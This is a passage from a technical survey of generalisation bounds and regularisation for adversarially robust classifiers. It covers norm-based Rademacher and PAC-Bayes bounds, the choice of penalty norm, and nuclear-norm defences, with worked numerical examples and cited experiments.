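εW·max(d^(1−1/s−1/p), 1)/(2√n)

and their lower bound has the same form, divided by √2. The upper and lower bounds on the whole adversarial complexity are never more than a factor of about 2.4 apart.

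The dimension drops out when 1/s + 1/p ≥ 1. An ℓ2 attack carries no dimension penalty if the constraint is ℓ2 or ℓ1, and an ℓ1 attack carries none under any constraint. An ℓ∞ attack is the hardest case, because only p = 1 avoids the penalty. Awasthi and colleagues recommend choosing p between 1 and the exponent of the norm dual to the attack. Like the table, this advice accounts only for the penalty from the attack, not for how well the constrained class can fit the data.

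Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, derive nearly the same formula by changing the functions instead of the loss. They replace each classifier f with a function Ψf that accounts for the attack. For an example labelled +1, Ψf is the lowest score that f gives to any input within the attack budget, and for one labelled −1 it is the highest. If the loss never increases with the margin, the ordinary loss of Ψf equals the adversarial loss of f, so standard learning theory applies directly to the transformed class.

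For a linear classifier, Ψf is the original score shifted by ε times the dual norm, towards the wrong label. If the ℓ2 norm of the weights is at most M₂, their dual norm at most M∗ and the ℓ2 norm of every input at most R, the complexity of the transformed class is at most

M₂R/√n + εM∗/(2√n)

The dimension does not appear in this formula, and Khim and Loh conclude that attacks have "somewhat limited effects" on generalisation. Yin and colleagues use almost the same mathematics but stress an unavoidable dependence on dimension. Which conclusion applies depends on what we assume about M∗. If we know only that the ℓ2 norm is at most 1, M∗ for an ℓ∞ attack can be as large as √d, which makes the bound depend on dimension. If we have good reason to limit M∗ directly, we can avoid that dependence.

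Khim and Loh's method also gives a more informative training term for the hinge loss, which is zero for margins above 1 and rises linearly below that. The adversarial training loss is at most the ordinary training loss plus ε‖w‖∗ times the share of training examples whose margin under attack is below 1. If ε‖w‖∗ = 0.8 and a quarter of the examples fall short, the addition is 0.2. Bounds that guard against every nearby data distribution would add the full 0.8, which is needlessly pessimistic when a good robust classifier exists. (For neural networks the corresponding transformation gives only an upper bound on adversarial loss.)

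*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) bounds the generalisation gap without using random signs. Its bound is the most that the loss can change when the data distribution shifts by a given distance. For linear classifiers, this is at most L times the largest dual norm times the distance between the training sample and the true distribution. Chu acknowledges that in high dimensions this distance shrinks only at the rate n^(−1/d). For 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions, n^(−1/d) is 0.986, so collecting that much data barely reduces the bound.

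### Choosing a norm in high dimensions

Upper bounds can suggest which norm to penalise, but they don't give the error each choice produces. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) calculates that error exactly for an idealised problem. The inputs are Gaussian, a hidden weight vector w⋆ determines the labels, possibly with noise, and adversarial training with a penalty produces the classifier ŵ. The number of examples n and the dimension d go to infinity at a fixed ratio α = n/d. The attack budget has to shrink as the dimension grows, because otherwise the attacker could flip every prediction.

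In this limit, the errors of ŵ depend only on its inner product with w⋆, its ℓ2 norm and its dual norm. Vilucchio and colleagues give a set of equations for these three numbers, so one can compute them without training a classifier. The ordinary error depends only on the angle between ŵ and w⋆. The adversarial robustness gap also depends on the ratio of ŵ's dual norm to its ℓ2 norm.

For example, suppose that inputs have d = 784 coordinates, each with standard deviation 1, and that an ℓ∞ attacker changes each coordinate by 0.01. One classifier spreads its weight equally over all the coordinates and another over a quarter of them, and each has a cosine of 0.9 with the true weights for its own task. With noiseless labels, both misclassify 14.4% of clean inputs. Under attack, the dense classifier misclassifies 27.8% and the sparser one 20.6%, because the sparser one's ratio of ℓ1 norm to ℓ2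 norm is 14 instead of 28.

Vilucchio and colleagues then compared penalties under ℓ∞ attacks, tuning each penalty to its best strength. With no attack, they expected an ℓ2 penalty to be best because the data are Gaussian. With α = 1, the best exponent moved smoothly from 2 towards 1 as the attack grew, so for medium-sized attacks an intermediate penalty such as ℓ1.5 beat both ℓ1 and ℓ2. The ℓ1 penalty beat ℓ2 most clearly when attacks were strong and data were scarce. Simulations with d = 1,000 agreed with the calculations.

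The ℓ1 penalty has the advantage because its adversarial robustness gap vanishes as α approaches zero, while the gaps under ℓ2 and ℓ3 do not. With so little data, however, no method can find the direction of w⋆, and the ordinary error approaches 50%. At that extreme, the ℓ1 penalty produces classifiers that are nearly useless, though an attacker can hardly make them worse.

Their complexity bound covers attacks that can change some features more than others. It again consists of an ordinary term plus ε/(2√n) times the largest dual norm in the class. Suppose the attacker can change one feature by up to ε/2 and another by up to 2ε. An ordinary ℓ2 constraint with W = 1 allows a dual norm of 2, since all the weight could be on the second feature. A constraint on the dual norm penalises weight on that feature more heavily and, for the same W, halves the term due to the attack. In their calculations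 for such attacks, the dual-norm penalty also gave the lowest adversarial error, and its advantage grew with ε. The agreement between the calculations and the bound is better evidence for the dual norm than the bound alone, to which the caution about equal W still applies.

Training without an explicit penalty still involves a choice of norm. Vilucchio and colleagues cite earlier results showing that plain gradient descent on a linear classifier behaves like training with an ℓ2 penalty, while related algorithms favour other norms. Training against ℓ∞ attacks with plain gradient descent and no explicit penalty therefore in effect selects ℓ2.

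### A small gap with a high adversarial risk

The Rademacher bounds control the robust generalisation gap but not the adversarial robustness gap. The same dual norm affects both gaps, but more data shrinks only its effect on the generalisation gap towards zero. In the MNIST example, an attack can lower the margin of a classifier with ℓ2 norm 1 by as much as ε√d = 2.8, however much training data there is. The attack's term in the complexity bound is 2.8 divided by √n, or 0.011.

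With the halved attack term, images of norm up to 10, and a loss between 0 and 1 with L = 1, the full bound on the robust generalisation gap is 0.11 at 95% confidence, compared with 0.10 without an attack. By this measure, robust learning is barely harder than ordinary learning. But if the best classifier in the class has an average adversarial loss of 0.9 on the training set, a small gap only means that it will do about as badly on new data. The bound also holds in the other direction, so its adversarial risk would almost certainly be at least 0.79.

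Yin and colleagues found that a stronger ℓ1 penalty narrowed the robust generalisation gap of linear classifiers on MNIST. A narrower gap does not by itself show that a classifier is better, because a penalty strong enough to set every weight to zero would close the gap completely.

Adversarial risk can also remain high when the classifier is close to correct. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) considers only perturbations perpendicular to w⋆, which leave the true score, and therefore the correct label, unchanged. Such an attack can exploit only the part of ŵ that is perpendicular to w⋆. At a fixed budget, the probability that a successful attack exists still approaches 100% as the dimension grows, unless ŵ and w⋆ align perfectly or the weights have some special structure such as sparsity.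 For Gaussian inputs of typical length 1, a cosine of 0.9 between ŵ and w⋆, and an ℓ2 attack of length 0.1, the paper's formula implies that an attacker can flip 34% of predictions in 100 dimensions, 78% in 784 and practically all of them in 10,000. The number of training examples affects these figures only through the alignment between ŵ and w⋆.

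## What do norm bounds say about deep networks?

The bounds for linear classifiers depend on an exact formula for the worst perturbation. Deep networks have no such formula, and for several years researchers could bound the networks' robust generalisation gap only by changing the loss or adding strong assumptions. Newer proofs need neither, but their bounds for real networks are billions of times too large to guarantee anything.

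### Why the layer-by-layer argument fails

Without an attack, the usual proof bounds Rademacher complexity one layer at a time. Suppose layer j's weight matrix has Frobenius norm at most Mⱼ and every input has ℓ2 norm at most B. A single linear layer has Rademacher complexity at most BM₁/√n, and each further layer with ReLU units multiplies this by at most 2Mⱼ, so the bound for m layers is roughly B·2ᵐ·M₁M₂⋯Mₘ/√n. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir later reduced the factor 2ᵐ to √m, which for ten layers is a reduction from 1,024 to about 3.2.

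The proof peels off layers one at a time while holding the training inputs fixed. But an attacker chooses the inputs after seeing the whole network, so removing the last layer can change which inputs the attacker chooses. Suppose a network takes a single number x and has two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The original input is x = 0, and the attacker can move it anywhere between −1 and 1 to lower the score. If the last layer subtracts the second unit from the first, the score is x and the attacker picks −1. If it subtracts the first from the second, the score is −x and the attacker picks 1. The attacker's choice differs even though the first layer is the same, so the first layer's complexity under attack cannot be carried over to the full network.

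### Bounds on a substitute loss

Early work avoided this problem by bounding a surrogate loss that resembles the adversarial loss but contains no maximum over perturbations. Khim and Loh transformed the network into one whose ordinary loss is at least as large as the original network's adversarial loss. Yin and colleagues replaced the attacker's optimisation problem with an easier one for two-layer networks. Gao and Wang used the loss under a one-step attack as the surrogate.

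If the surrogate is never smaller than the adversarial loss, a bound on it also bounds adversarial risk. But Xiao and colleagues point out that it does not bound the robust generalisation gap. Write Sₙ(f) for the average surrogate loss on the training set. Subtracting Aₙ(f) from both sides of the bound gives

A(f) − Aₙ(f) ≤ [Sₙ(f) − Aₙ(f)] + complexity and confidence terms

Suppose that the adversarial training loss Aₙ(f) is 0.07, the surrogate training loss Sₙ(f) is 0.60 and the remaining terms add up to 0.05. Adversarial risk is then at most 0.65, but the robust generalisation gap could be as large as 0.58. More data shrinks the 0.05 but leaves the bracketed difference between the two training losses at 0.53. Adversarial training does nothing to keep that difference small either, because it minimises only Aₙ(f).

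The one-step surrogate also has a different weakness: it can be smaller than the adversarial loss. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was about ten percentage points more accurate against a one-step attack than against a twenty-step attack, and a bound on the one-step loss would not reflect that difference. Gao and Wang also had to assume that the loss gradient has length at least κ at every input, and their bound goes to infinity as κ goes to zero. Confident predictions break this assumption because they make the loss gradient almost vanish. *Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) still uses a one-step surrogate, for networks whose layers imitate the steps of a signal-reconstruction algorithm.

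### Comparing two networks at one point

Xiao and colleagues work with the true adversarial loss. Their proof, first posted in 2022, uses covering numbers. A cover of a class of functions is a finite list that has, for every function in the class, one within some distance ζ of it. The covering number is the length of the shortest such list. For classifiers of the form wx with |w| ≤ M and |x| ≤ B, a grid of weights gives a cover, because moving w by ζ/B changes wx by at most ζ. The grid needs about MB/ζ weights, or 100 for M = 1, B = 10 and ζ = 0.1.

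Under attack, two networks f and g reach their highest losses at different inputs, which makes it hard to say how far apart their adversarial losses are. Suppose that f has the higher adversarial loss and reaches it at x̄. The adversarial loss of g is at least its loss at x̄, so

(adversarial loss of f) − (adversarial loss of g) ≤ ℓ(f(x̄), y) − ℓ(g(x̄), y)

For instance, if the two adversarial losses are 0.9 and 0.6, the loss of g at x̄ is at most 0.6, and the networks' ordinary losses there differ by at least 0.3. Xiao and colleagues call x̄ an intermediate adversarial example. The proof doesn't require finding x̄, only that it lies within the attack budget and so has norm at most B + ε. In the one-weight example with ε = 0.5, the cover grows from 100 functions to 105.

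For a deep network, the proof replaces the layers of f with those of g one at a time. If layer j changes by δ in Frobenius norm, the other layers can magnify the change by at most the product of their norms, so the output moves by at most (B + ε)δ times that product. A fine enough grid of weight matrices for each layer therefore covers the whole class of adversarial losses. Because the grid consists of weights, it works for any inputs the attacker chooses. The drawback is that the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of weights N, so the final bound depends on N. A standard inequality, Dudley's integral, then converts the covering numbers into a bound on Rademacher complexity.

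### The bound and its non-adversarial counterpart

For two classes, an ℓ2 attack and a loss that changes no faster than the score, the result for a network with m layers and N weights is

Rad_adv ≤ (24/√n) · (B + ε) · √(N log(3m)) · M₁M₂⋯Mₘ

Here B + ε is the largest norm an attacked input can have, and the product of the Mⱼ limits how much the layers can stretch it. If all layers have width q, then N is about mq², so the bound grows in proportion to the width. For an ℓ∞ attack, B and ε are measured in the ℓ∞ norm and the bound gains a factor of √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10. With more than two classes, the constant doubles and the bound is divided by the required margin γ. The number of classes affects the size of the last layer but isn't a separate factor, unlike in Yin and colleagues' multiclass bound for linear classifiers.

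A small MNIST network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 88,500 weights. Suppose every weight matrix has Frobenius norm 1, every image has norm at most 10, and the attacker has a budget of 1. With 60,000 training images, the bound on Rademacher complexity is about 475. For losses between 0 and 1, a Rademacher complexity above 0.5 gives no guarantee, and reducing the bound to 0.5 would take about 54 billion images.

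The attack accounts for very little of this. Without constants, the bound of Golowich and colleagues for the same network with no attack is B√m·M₁M₂⋯Mₘ/√n, or 0.07, and the adversarial bound is about 20. The attack contributes a factor of 1.1 by raising B from 10 to 11. The rest of the 280-fold difference comes from the adversarial bound's dependence on the number of weights.

Xiao and colleagues describe their bound as "qualitatively comparable" to non-adversarial ones, citing a bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky that depends on width and depth in a similar way in the worst case. However, the bound by Xiao and colleagues contains a product of the layers' Frobenius norms, where the earlier bound has spectral norms. A 100 × 100 matrix whose singular values all equal 1 has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 10, so for ten such layers the product of spectral norms is 1 and the product of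 Frobenius norms is 10 billion. For two-layer networks, Xiao and colleagues improve on the bound of Awasthi and colleagues by removing a factor of √(log n), which is about 3.3 for MNIST.

They also prove a lower bound proportional to (B + ε)·M₁M₂⋯Mₘ/√n by building a network without ReLU units in which each layer after the first multiplies a single number by Mⱼ and passes it on. This network is a linear classifier whose weights can have norm up to the full product, so the product of norms is unavoidable for some networks and datasets. The factor √(N log(3m)) does not appear in the lower bound, and it may reflect the proof technique more than any real difficulty with wide networks.

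### Weight norms in trained networks

To see whether the terms in the bound track real behaviour, Xiao and colleagues trained 88 VGG networks, a family of convolutional image classifiers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained some normally and others adversarially, using PGD at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ with 20 steps in training and 40 at test time. For each network they multiplied the Frobenius norms of all the layers and divided the product by the margin to correct for the overall scale of the weights. They took the margin as the 5th percentile over the training set, measured on attacked images for the adversarially trained networks.

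Adversarially trained networks consistently had the larger ratio, mostly because their norms were larger. Their smaller margins had only a modest effect. The table shows error rates and gaps for a 19-layer network on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Test images | Training error (%) | Test error (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 0 | 10.45 | 10.45 |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 100 | 100 | 0 |
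| Adversarial | Clean | 0 | 26.34 | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02 | 58.92 | 58.90 |

Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise from 10.45 to 26.34 points to the larger weight norms. This is plausible because the same non-adversarial bound applies to both networks, and only the weights and margins differ. But adversarial training changes much else about a network, so comparing the two training methods can't isolate the effect of the norms.

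They attribute the further rise to 58.90 points to the factors that the attack adds to the bound. This is harder to accept because, if pixel values go up to 1, a budget of 8/255 raises B + ε by about 3%, while the gap more than doubles. The other added factor is the width, which the lower bound does not support.

Weight decay gives a more direct test because it is meant to change the norms. Adding it to adversarial training reduced both the product of norms and the robust generalisation gap. But as Xiao and colleagues raised its strength from 0.001 to 0.009, training error rose, and at 0.009 the network learned nothing, with 90% error on both training and test images. The smallest norm measure, reached at 0.004, was 6.01 × 10¹², still three times the 1.90 × 10¹² of ordinary training. They suggest that networks with small weights can't fit the attacked training images, but say larger experiments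 are needed to confirm this. They used a weight decay of 0.0005 for most runs because it gave the best robust accuracy, although the norms were smallest at a setting eight times stronger.

### Perturbing the weights instead of covering them

Another family of bounds treats a network as simple if its weights can tolerate a lot of noise. A PAC-Bayes bound applies to randomly drawn weights, and it depends on how far their distribution diverges from one fixed before training. If the fixed distribution is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation τ, and the random weights are the trained weights w plus noise drawn from that distribution, the divergence is at most ‖w‖₂²/(2τ²), so more noise gives a better bound.

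The noise must not disturb the predictions too much. If it changes every margin by less than γ/2 with probability at least one half, the result carries over to the trained network itself:

error rate ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + 4√((‖w‖₂²/(2τ²) + log(6n/δ))/(n − 1))

Suppose ‖w‖₂² = 100, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05. If the network tolerates noise with τ = 1, the last term is about 0.14. If it tolerates only τ = 0.1, the term is 1.27 and the bound is vacuous.

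How much noise a network tolerates depends on how much its layers amplify a change. A small change to one layer can be stretched by every other layer, each by up to its spectral norm. Let Sⱼ and Fⱼ be the spectral and Frobenius norms of layer j. Without an attack, the second term of the bound is then proportional to B√Φ/(γ√n), apart from factors for width and depth, with

Φ = (S₁S₂⋯Sₘ)² · Σ Fⱼ²/Sⱼ²

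Each ratio Fⱼ²/Sⱼ² equals 1 for a rank-one matrix and q for a q × q matrix whose singular values are all equal.

Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, extended this argument to three gradient-based attacks. Changing the weights now also changes the attack, and the change can be abrupt. A one-step ℓ2 attack scales the loss gradient to length ε, so where the gradient is almost zero, a tiny change in the weights can reverse the perturbation. Like Gao and Wang, Farnia and colleagues therefore assumed that the gradient has length at least κ everywhere near the data. They also required smooth activation functions, which rules out ReLU. For the one-step attack, their bound contains the extra factor

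1 + (ε/κ) · (S₁S₂⋯Sₘ) · (S₁ + S₁S₂ + … + S₁S₂⋯Sₘ)

With ten layers of spectral norm 2 and ε = κ, this factor is about 2.1 million.

Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, removed the factor, the assumption about κ and the restriction to particular attacks, and their result covers ReLU networks. They track the lowest margin any attack within the budget can produce, whereas Farnia and colleagues tracked the scores under one specific attack. By the same reasoning as for intermediate adversarial examples, if a change in the weights moves the margin at any input x by at most C‖x‖, it moves the lowest margin by at most C(‖x‖ + ε). The rest of the non-adversarial proof then works with B + ε in place of B.

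The same method handles attacks that are not defined by a norm, as long as the attacked inputs have bounded length. It also extends to simple residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. For these networks, Sⱼ + 1 replaces Sⱼ in the bound, so ten layers of spectral norm 1 contribute a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Xiao, Sun and Luo conclude that the extra terms in earlier bounds were mathematical artefacts and do not explain poor robust generalisation. They think the larger Φ of adversarially trained networks is the more likely cause. The first claim follows from their proof, at least for the terms it eliminates. The second is only a hypothesis, because an upper bound can be large for reasons unrelated to the actual gap.

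### How large the bounds are

Ten layers of spectral norm 2 give a product of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and twenty give more than a million. The product is often far larger than the true sensitivity, because the direction one layer stretches most need not be the direction the next stretches most. For example, a ten-layer network can alternate the matrices diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2). Each matrix has spectral norm 2, but each consecutive pair multiplies to the identity, so the network returns any non-negative input unchanged. The product of the spectral norms bounds the magnification of a perturbation at 1,024, while the network's true Lipschitz constant in ℓ2 is 1.

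Xiao, Sun and Luo computed their bound and its non-adversarial counterpart for 19-layer VGG networks.

| Dataset | Ordinary gap (%) | Ordinary bound | Robust gap (%) | Robust bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.13 | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 9.67 | 3.23 × 10⁴ |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.21 | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 51.41 | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.61 | 3.41 × 10¹¹ | 78.82 | 1.66 × 10¹³ |

Both CIFAR-10 bounds exceed 10⁹, although no gap in error rates can exceed 1. Since the bounds shrink with √n, bringing the robust one down to 1 would take around 10²⁶ training images with the same weights and margin. Xiao, Sun and Luo acknowledge that the size of such bounds is an open problem with or without attacks. (Some other PAC-Bayes bounds do give useful values.)

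### Two defences of vacuous bounds

A bound with a useless value might still rank models correctly, if it is larger for models that generalise worse. The table offers some support for this, since in 13 of the 15 pairs among its six entries, the entry with the larger bound also has the larger gap. But the entries differ in dataset and training method, and guessing that harder datasets and adversarial training produce larger gaps would do about as well. The sizes of the differences don't match either. On MNIST, the robust gap is 8.6 times the ordinary gap, while the bound is 2.4 times as large. On CIFAR-100, the gap is 3.3 times as large and the bound is 49 times as large.

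A convincing test would hold the dataset and training method fixed, vary one choice at a time, such as width or learning rate, and check whether the bound predicts the order of the robust generalisation gaps. It would also need to beat trivial predictors such as the number of weights. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) cites a 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues as evidence that norm-based bounds can even be anti-correlated with generalisation, though this concerns ordinary generalisation. (Larger tests of this kind exist for robustness as well.)

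The other defence of the bounds is that they suggest useful regularisers. Testing this requires training networks with and without a penalty on the quantity in the bound, tuning both equally well, and comparing their adversarial risk on test images, not just their robust generalisation gaps.

Farnia and colleagues come closest to this. During adversarial training, they rescaled any layer whose spectral norm exceeded a cap, which they chose using 500 validation images. On CIFAR-10, this raised the adversarial test accuracy of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, by 9 points against one-step attacks, 11 against multi-step attacks and 4 against an attack that penalises larger perturbations. Test accuracy improved in almost all of the 42 combinations of dataset, network and training method they tested. These runs used no other regulariser, so they show a gain over unregularised training but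 not whether a spectral cap beats the alternatives.

The cap made AlexNet somewhat more robust even without adversarial training. Adversarial training alone helped more, and combining the two worked best. Roth and colleagues likewise found that penalising the spectral norms of the weight matrices added little robustness by itself. The cap seems most useful for improving generalisation once adversarial training has reduced the network's sensitivity near the training data.

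Even so, the gains are weak evidence for the bounds that inspired the method. With one-step adversarial training, the cap tightened AlexNet's bound by a factor of about 100,000, while the robust generalisation gap fell from 44 points to 30. With ordinary training, it tightened the bound by a factor of about 100, but training accuracy stayed at 100% and test accuracy at 79%.

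## Does a nuclear-norm penalty make a network more robust?

For a linear classifier with matrix-shaped inputs, a nuclear-norm penalty is exactly justified only against an attack that researchers rarely use. In a neural network, the penalty lowers sensitivity by shrinking the weights, but it also concentrates them in a few directions, which raises sensitivity for weights of a given overall size. Experimental results conflict on whether the penalty helps, probably in part because only some experiments hold the overall size of the weights fixed.

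### The attack that the nuclear norm measures

Suppose that each input is a matrix X, such as a greyscale image, and that the score is ⟨W, X⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. As with any linear score, the worst attack lowers the margin by ε times the dual norm of the weights. The dual of the spectral norm is the nuclear norm, one case of a general pairing between norms of singular values that Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014) describe in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*. If the attacker's perturbation can have any spectral norm up to ε, the margin therefore falls by exactly

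ε(s₁ + s₂ + …)

where the sᵢ are the singular values of W.

To see why, write W as s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where the sᵢ are the singular values, the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the vᵢ. A perturbation of spectral norm ε can change each uᵢᵀXvᵢ by at most ε, so it can change the score by at most ε times the sum of the singular values. The perturbation ε(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …), with its sign chosen to lower the margin, reaches this bound. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has two singular values of √2, so a perturbation of spectral norm 0.1 can lower the margin by about 0.28.

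At the same ε, a spectral-norm limit allows the attacker more perturbations than an ℓ2 limit and fewer than the usual pixel-wise ℓ∞ limit, because a matrix's largest absolute entry never exceeds its spectral norm, which never exceeds its Frobenius norm. With a spectral budget of 0.28 on a 28 × 28 image, an attacker can brighten every pixel by 0.01 or change a single pixel by 0.28. The attacker can also change every pixel by 0.053 if the signs of the changes form a suitably irregular pattern.

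A nuclear-norm penalty can favour less robust weights if the attacker perturbs each pixel separately. For example, a weight matrix for 28 × 28 images with 1/28 at every pixel has the same Frobenius norm, 1, as one with 1/√28 at each diagonal pixel and zero elsewhere. The uniform matrix has rank one and nuclear norm 1, while the diagonal matrix has nuclear norm 5.3, so the penalty strongly favours the uniform one. But the damage from a pixel-wise attack is proportional to the ℓ1 norm, which is 28 for the uniform matrix and 5.3 for the diagonal one, so the attack does over five times as much damage with the uniform matrix.

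### The matching capacity bound

The same duality limits capacity. If W can be any matrix with nuclear norm at most M, the best match to a set of random signs is M times the spectral norm of the randomly signed sum of the inputs. Suppose that the inputs are d₁ × d₂ matrices with spectral norm at most B. A standard inequality for random sums of matrices then gives

Rad ≤ MB√(2 log(d₁ + d₂)/n)

A spectral attack adds at most εM/(2√n), by the argument used earlier for other dual norms. The input dimensions appear only in the logarithm.

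Whether a nuclear-norm constraint improves on a Frobenius constraint depends on the images. For 60,000 images of 28 × 28 pixels, each with ℓ2 norm 10, limiting the Frobenius norm of W to 1 bounds the ordinary complexity at 0.041. If the 28 singular values of each image are equal, its spectral norm is 1.89, and the nuclear-norm bound with M = 1 is 0.022. However, a matrix of rank r and Frobenius norm 1 can have a nuclear norm as large as √r, so M may have to be √r. The nuclear-norm bound is then smaller than the Frobenius bound only up to rank 3. For images of 224 × 224 pixels, the same calculation gives a smaller nuclear-norm bound up to rank 18.

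Photographs usually have a few large singular values and many small ones, so their spectral norm is close to their ℓ2 norm. In the extreme case, where images have rank one, B is 10 and the nuclear-norm bound rises to 0.116, nearly three times the Frobenius bound. Favoring low rank therefore does little to reduce capacity when the inputs already have low rank.

### When a robust problem equals a penalised one

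Bertsimas and Copenhaver prove another link between robustness and the nuclear norm, for the task of recovering an unknown matrix X from incomplete or noisy observations Y. A film service faces this task when it estimates how its users would rate every film from the few ratings they have given. The adversary distorts X with a linear map Δ, and g measures the size of the error. If the adversary may use any linear map for which g(Δ(Z)) ≤ λh(Z) for every matrix Z, where h is a norm, then

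max over Δ of g(Y − X − Δ(X)) = g(Y − X) + λh(X)

The left side can't be larger than the right because of the triangle inequality. The adversary reaches the limit by choosing a map that sends X to a multiple of the existing error Y − X, so the distortion adds directly to that error. For example, if the existing error is 2, λ = 0.1 and h(X) = 5, the worst-case error is 2.5.

With h as the nuclear norm and g as the Frobenius norm over the observed entries, the right side is the usual objective for low-rank matrix completion. Bertsimas and Copenhaver obtain the same set of allowed maps from the rank alone, by requiring that g(Δ(Z)) be at most λ times the rank of Z for every Z with spectral norm at most 1. This addresses the apparent circularity of using the nuclear norm to define the allowed maps.

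Other limits on the adversary lead to other penalties, or to none. If the limit is on the spectral norm of the map itself and the loss is the Frobenius norm, the penalty is the Frobenius norm of X, not its nuclear norm. If the loss is instead the ℓp norm of the entries, the equality under this limit holds only when p is 1, 2 or ∞. For the same ℓp losses, if the limit is on the ℓq norm of the map's entries, the equality holds only when p is 1, q or ∞.

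Outside these cases, penalties give only upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, and the bounds can be far apart. For example, if an adversary can change every entry of the data matrix by up to λ in linear regression with an ℓ2 loss on 10,000 data points, the lower bound uses a penalty of λ times the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients, and the upper bound uses 100λ times that norm. Bertsimas and Copenhaver also show that the robust and penalised problems may have no solution in common at any penalty strength.

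The theorem doesn't cover a network under attack. It assumes an adversary who distorts the matrix being estimated, whereas an attack on a network changes the input. It also assumes that the loss is a norm of an error, which cross-entropy is not.

### Four matrices that researchers penalise

A defence can apply the nuclear norm to several different matrices, and a small value means something different for each.

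| Matrix | What a small nuclear norm means | Does it limit sensitivity? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a layer | The layer has small weights, or passes on few directions | Only if the other layers do not compensate |
| Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the input | Near this input, the outputs respond weakly, or to few directions | Yes, near the inputs where training applies the penalty |
| Changes in output under attack, over a batch of images | The attacks change the outputs little, or in similar ways | Yes, for the attacks used in training |
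| The input image | The image is close to low rank | No |

The "only if" in the first row matters because rescaling a ReLU network's layers can lower one layer's nuclear norm without changing the function. For example, dividing one layer's weights by ten and multiplying the next layer's by ten leaves the function unchanged but reduces the first layer's nuclear norm by a factor of ten.

A penalty on the Jacobian avoids this problem, but computing the singular values of a large Jacobian at every training step takes a lot of computation. In *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning*, Scarvelis and Solomon (2024) avoid that step by using an identity: the nuclear norm of a matrix J is the minimum of (‖A‖F² + ‖B‖F²)/2 over all factorisations J = AB. For example, J = diag(4, 1) has nuclear norm 5, and A = B = diag(2, 1) attains this minimum, since (5 + 5)/2 = 5. They can therefore split a network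 into two parts and penalise the squared Frobenius norm of each part's Jacobian. They approximate these norms by adding noise and measuring how the outputs change. They applied the method to denoising and representation learning, so it remains a plausible defence without direct evidence of robustness. The same identity implies that weight decay on two consecutive linear layers acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product.

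*Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2021) introduced nuclear-norm adversarial training (NuAT). For each batch of images, NuAT forms a matrix in which each row is the change that an attack causes in the network's outputs for one image. The attack is designed to increase the nuclear norm of this matrix, and training is designed to reduce it. If the outputs for two images both shift by 0.3 in the same direction, the nuclear norm is 0.42, but if they shift in perpendicular directions it is 0.6, so the objective favors attacks that cause varied changes. NuAT uses a one-step attack to save time, and later evaluations reported that it can collapse at large perturbation budgets, leaving a network that resists the one-step attack but not a stronger one. NuAT's results are evidence about a kind of adversarial training and provide little evidence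 about low-rank weights.

ME-Net (2019) deletes random pixels from an image and fills them in by low-rank matrix completion before classifying it. The reconstruction is meant to destroy an attack's fine pattern. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) designed an attack for this defence and cut the accuracy of the nuclear-norm version to 13%. A low-rank image can still contain an adversarial perturbation, since the perturbation may also have low rank. For example, brightening every pixel equally adds a rank-one matrix.

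The rest of the evidence concerns the weights themselves.

### Projecting onto the data

*On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Langenberg, Balda et al., 2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect low-rank weights to improve robustness. Suppose all the data lie in a subspace, and let Q be the orthogonal projection onto it. Replacing the weights w of a linear classifier with Qw leaves the scores of clean inputs unchanged, because ⟨Qw, x⟩ = ⟨w, Qx⟩ = ⟨w, x⟩ for every x in the subspace. But it can remove a component of w that affects the score only when an attacker moves an input out of the subspace.

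In MNIST's images of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black. A classifier with a weight of 0.01 on each of 100 such pixels makes the same predictions on clean images as one that ignores those pixels. But an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.1 can use those weights to lower every margin by an extra 0.1, which the projection prevents.

The theorem needs a condition on what Langenberg and colleagues call effective sparsity, the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm, which is smaller for sparser vectors. If the effective sparsity of Qw is no greater than that of w, then Qw is at least as robust to ℓ∞ attacks. The proof takes two steps. A projection cannot lengthen a vector, so the ℓ2 norm of Qw is at most that of w. The ℓ1 norm is the effective sparsity times the ℓ2 norm, and neither factor has increased, so the attacker's advantage ε‖Qw‖₁ is at most ε‖w‖₁. (The proof prints the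 condition with the inequality reversed, but the statement of the theorem has it the right way round.)

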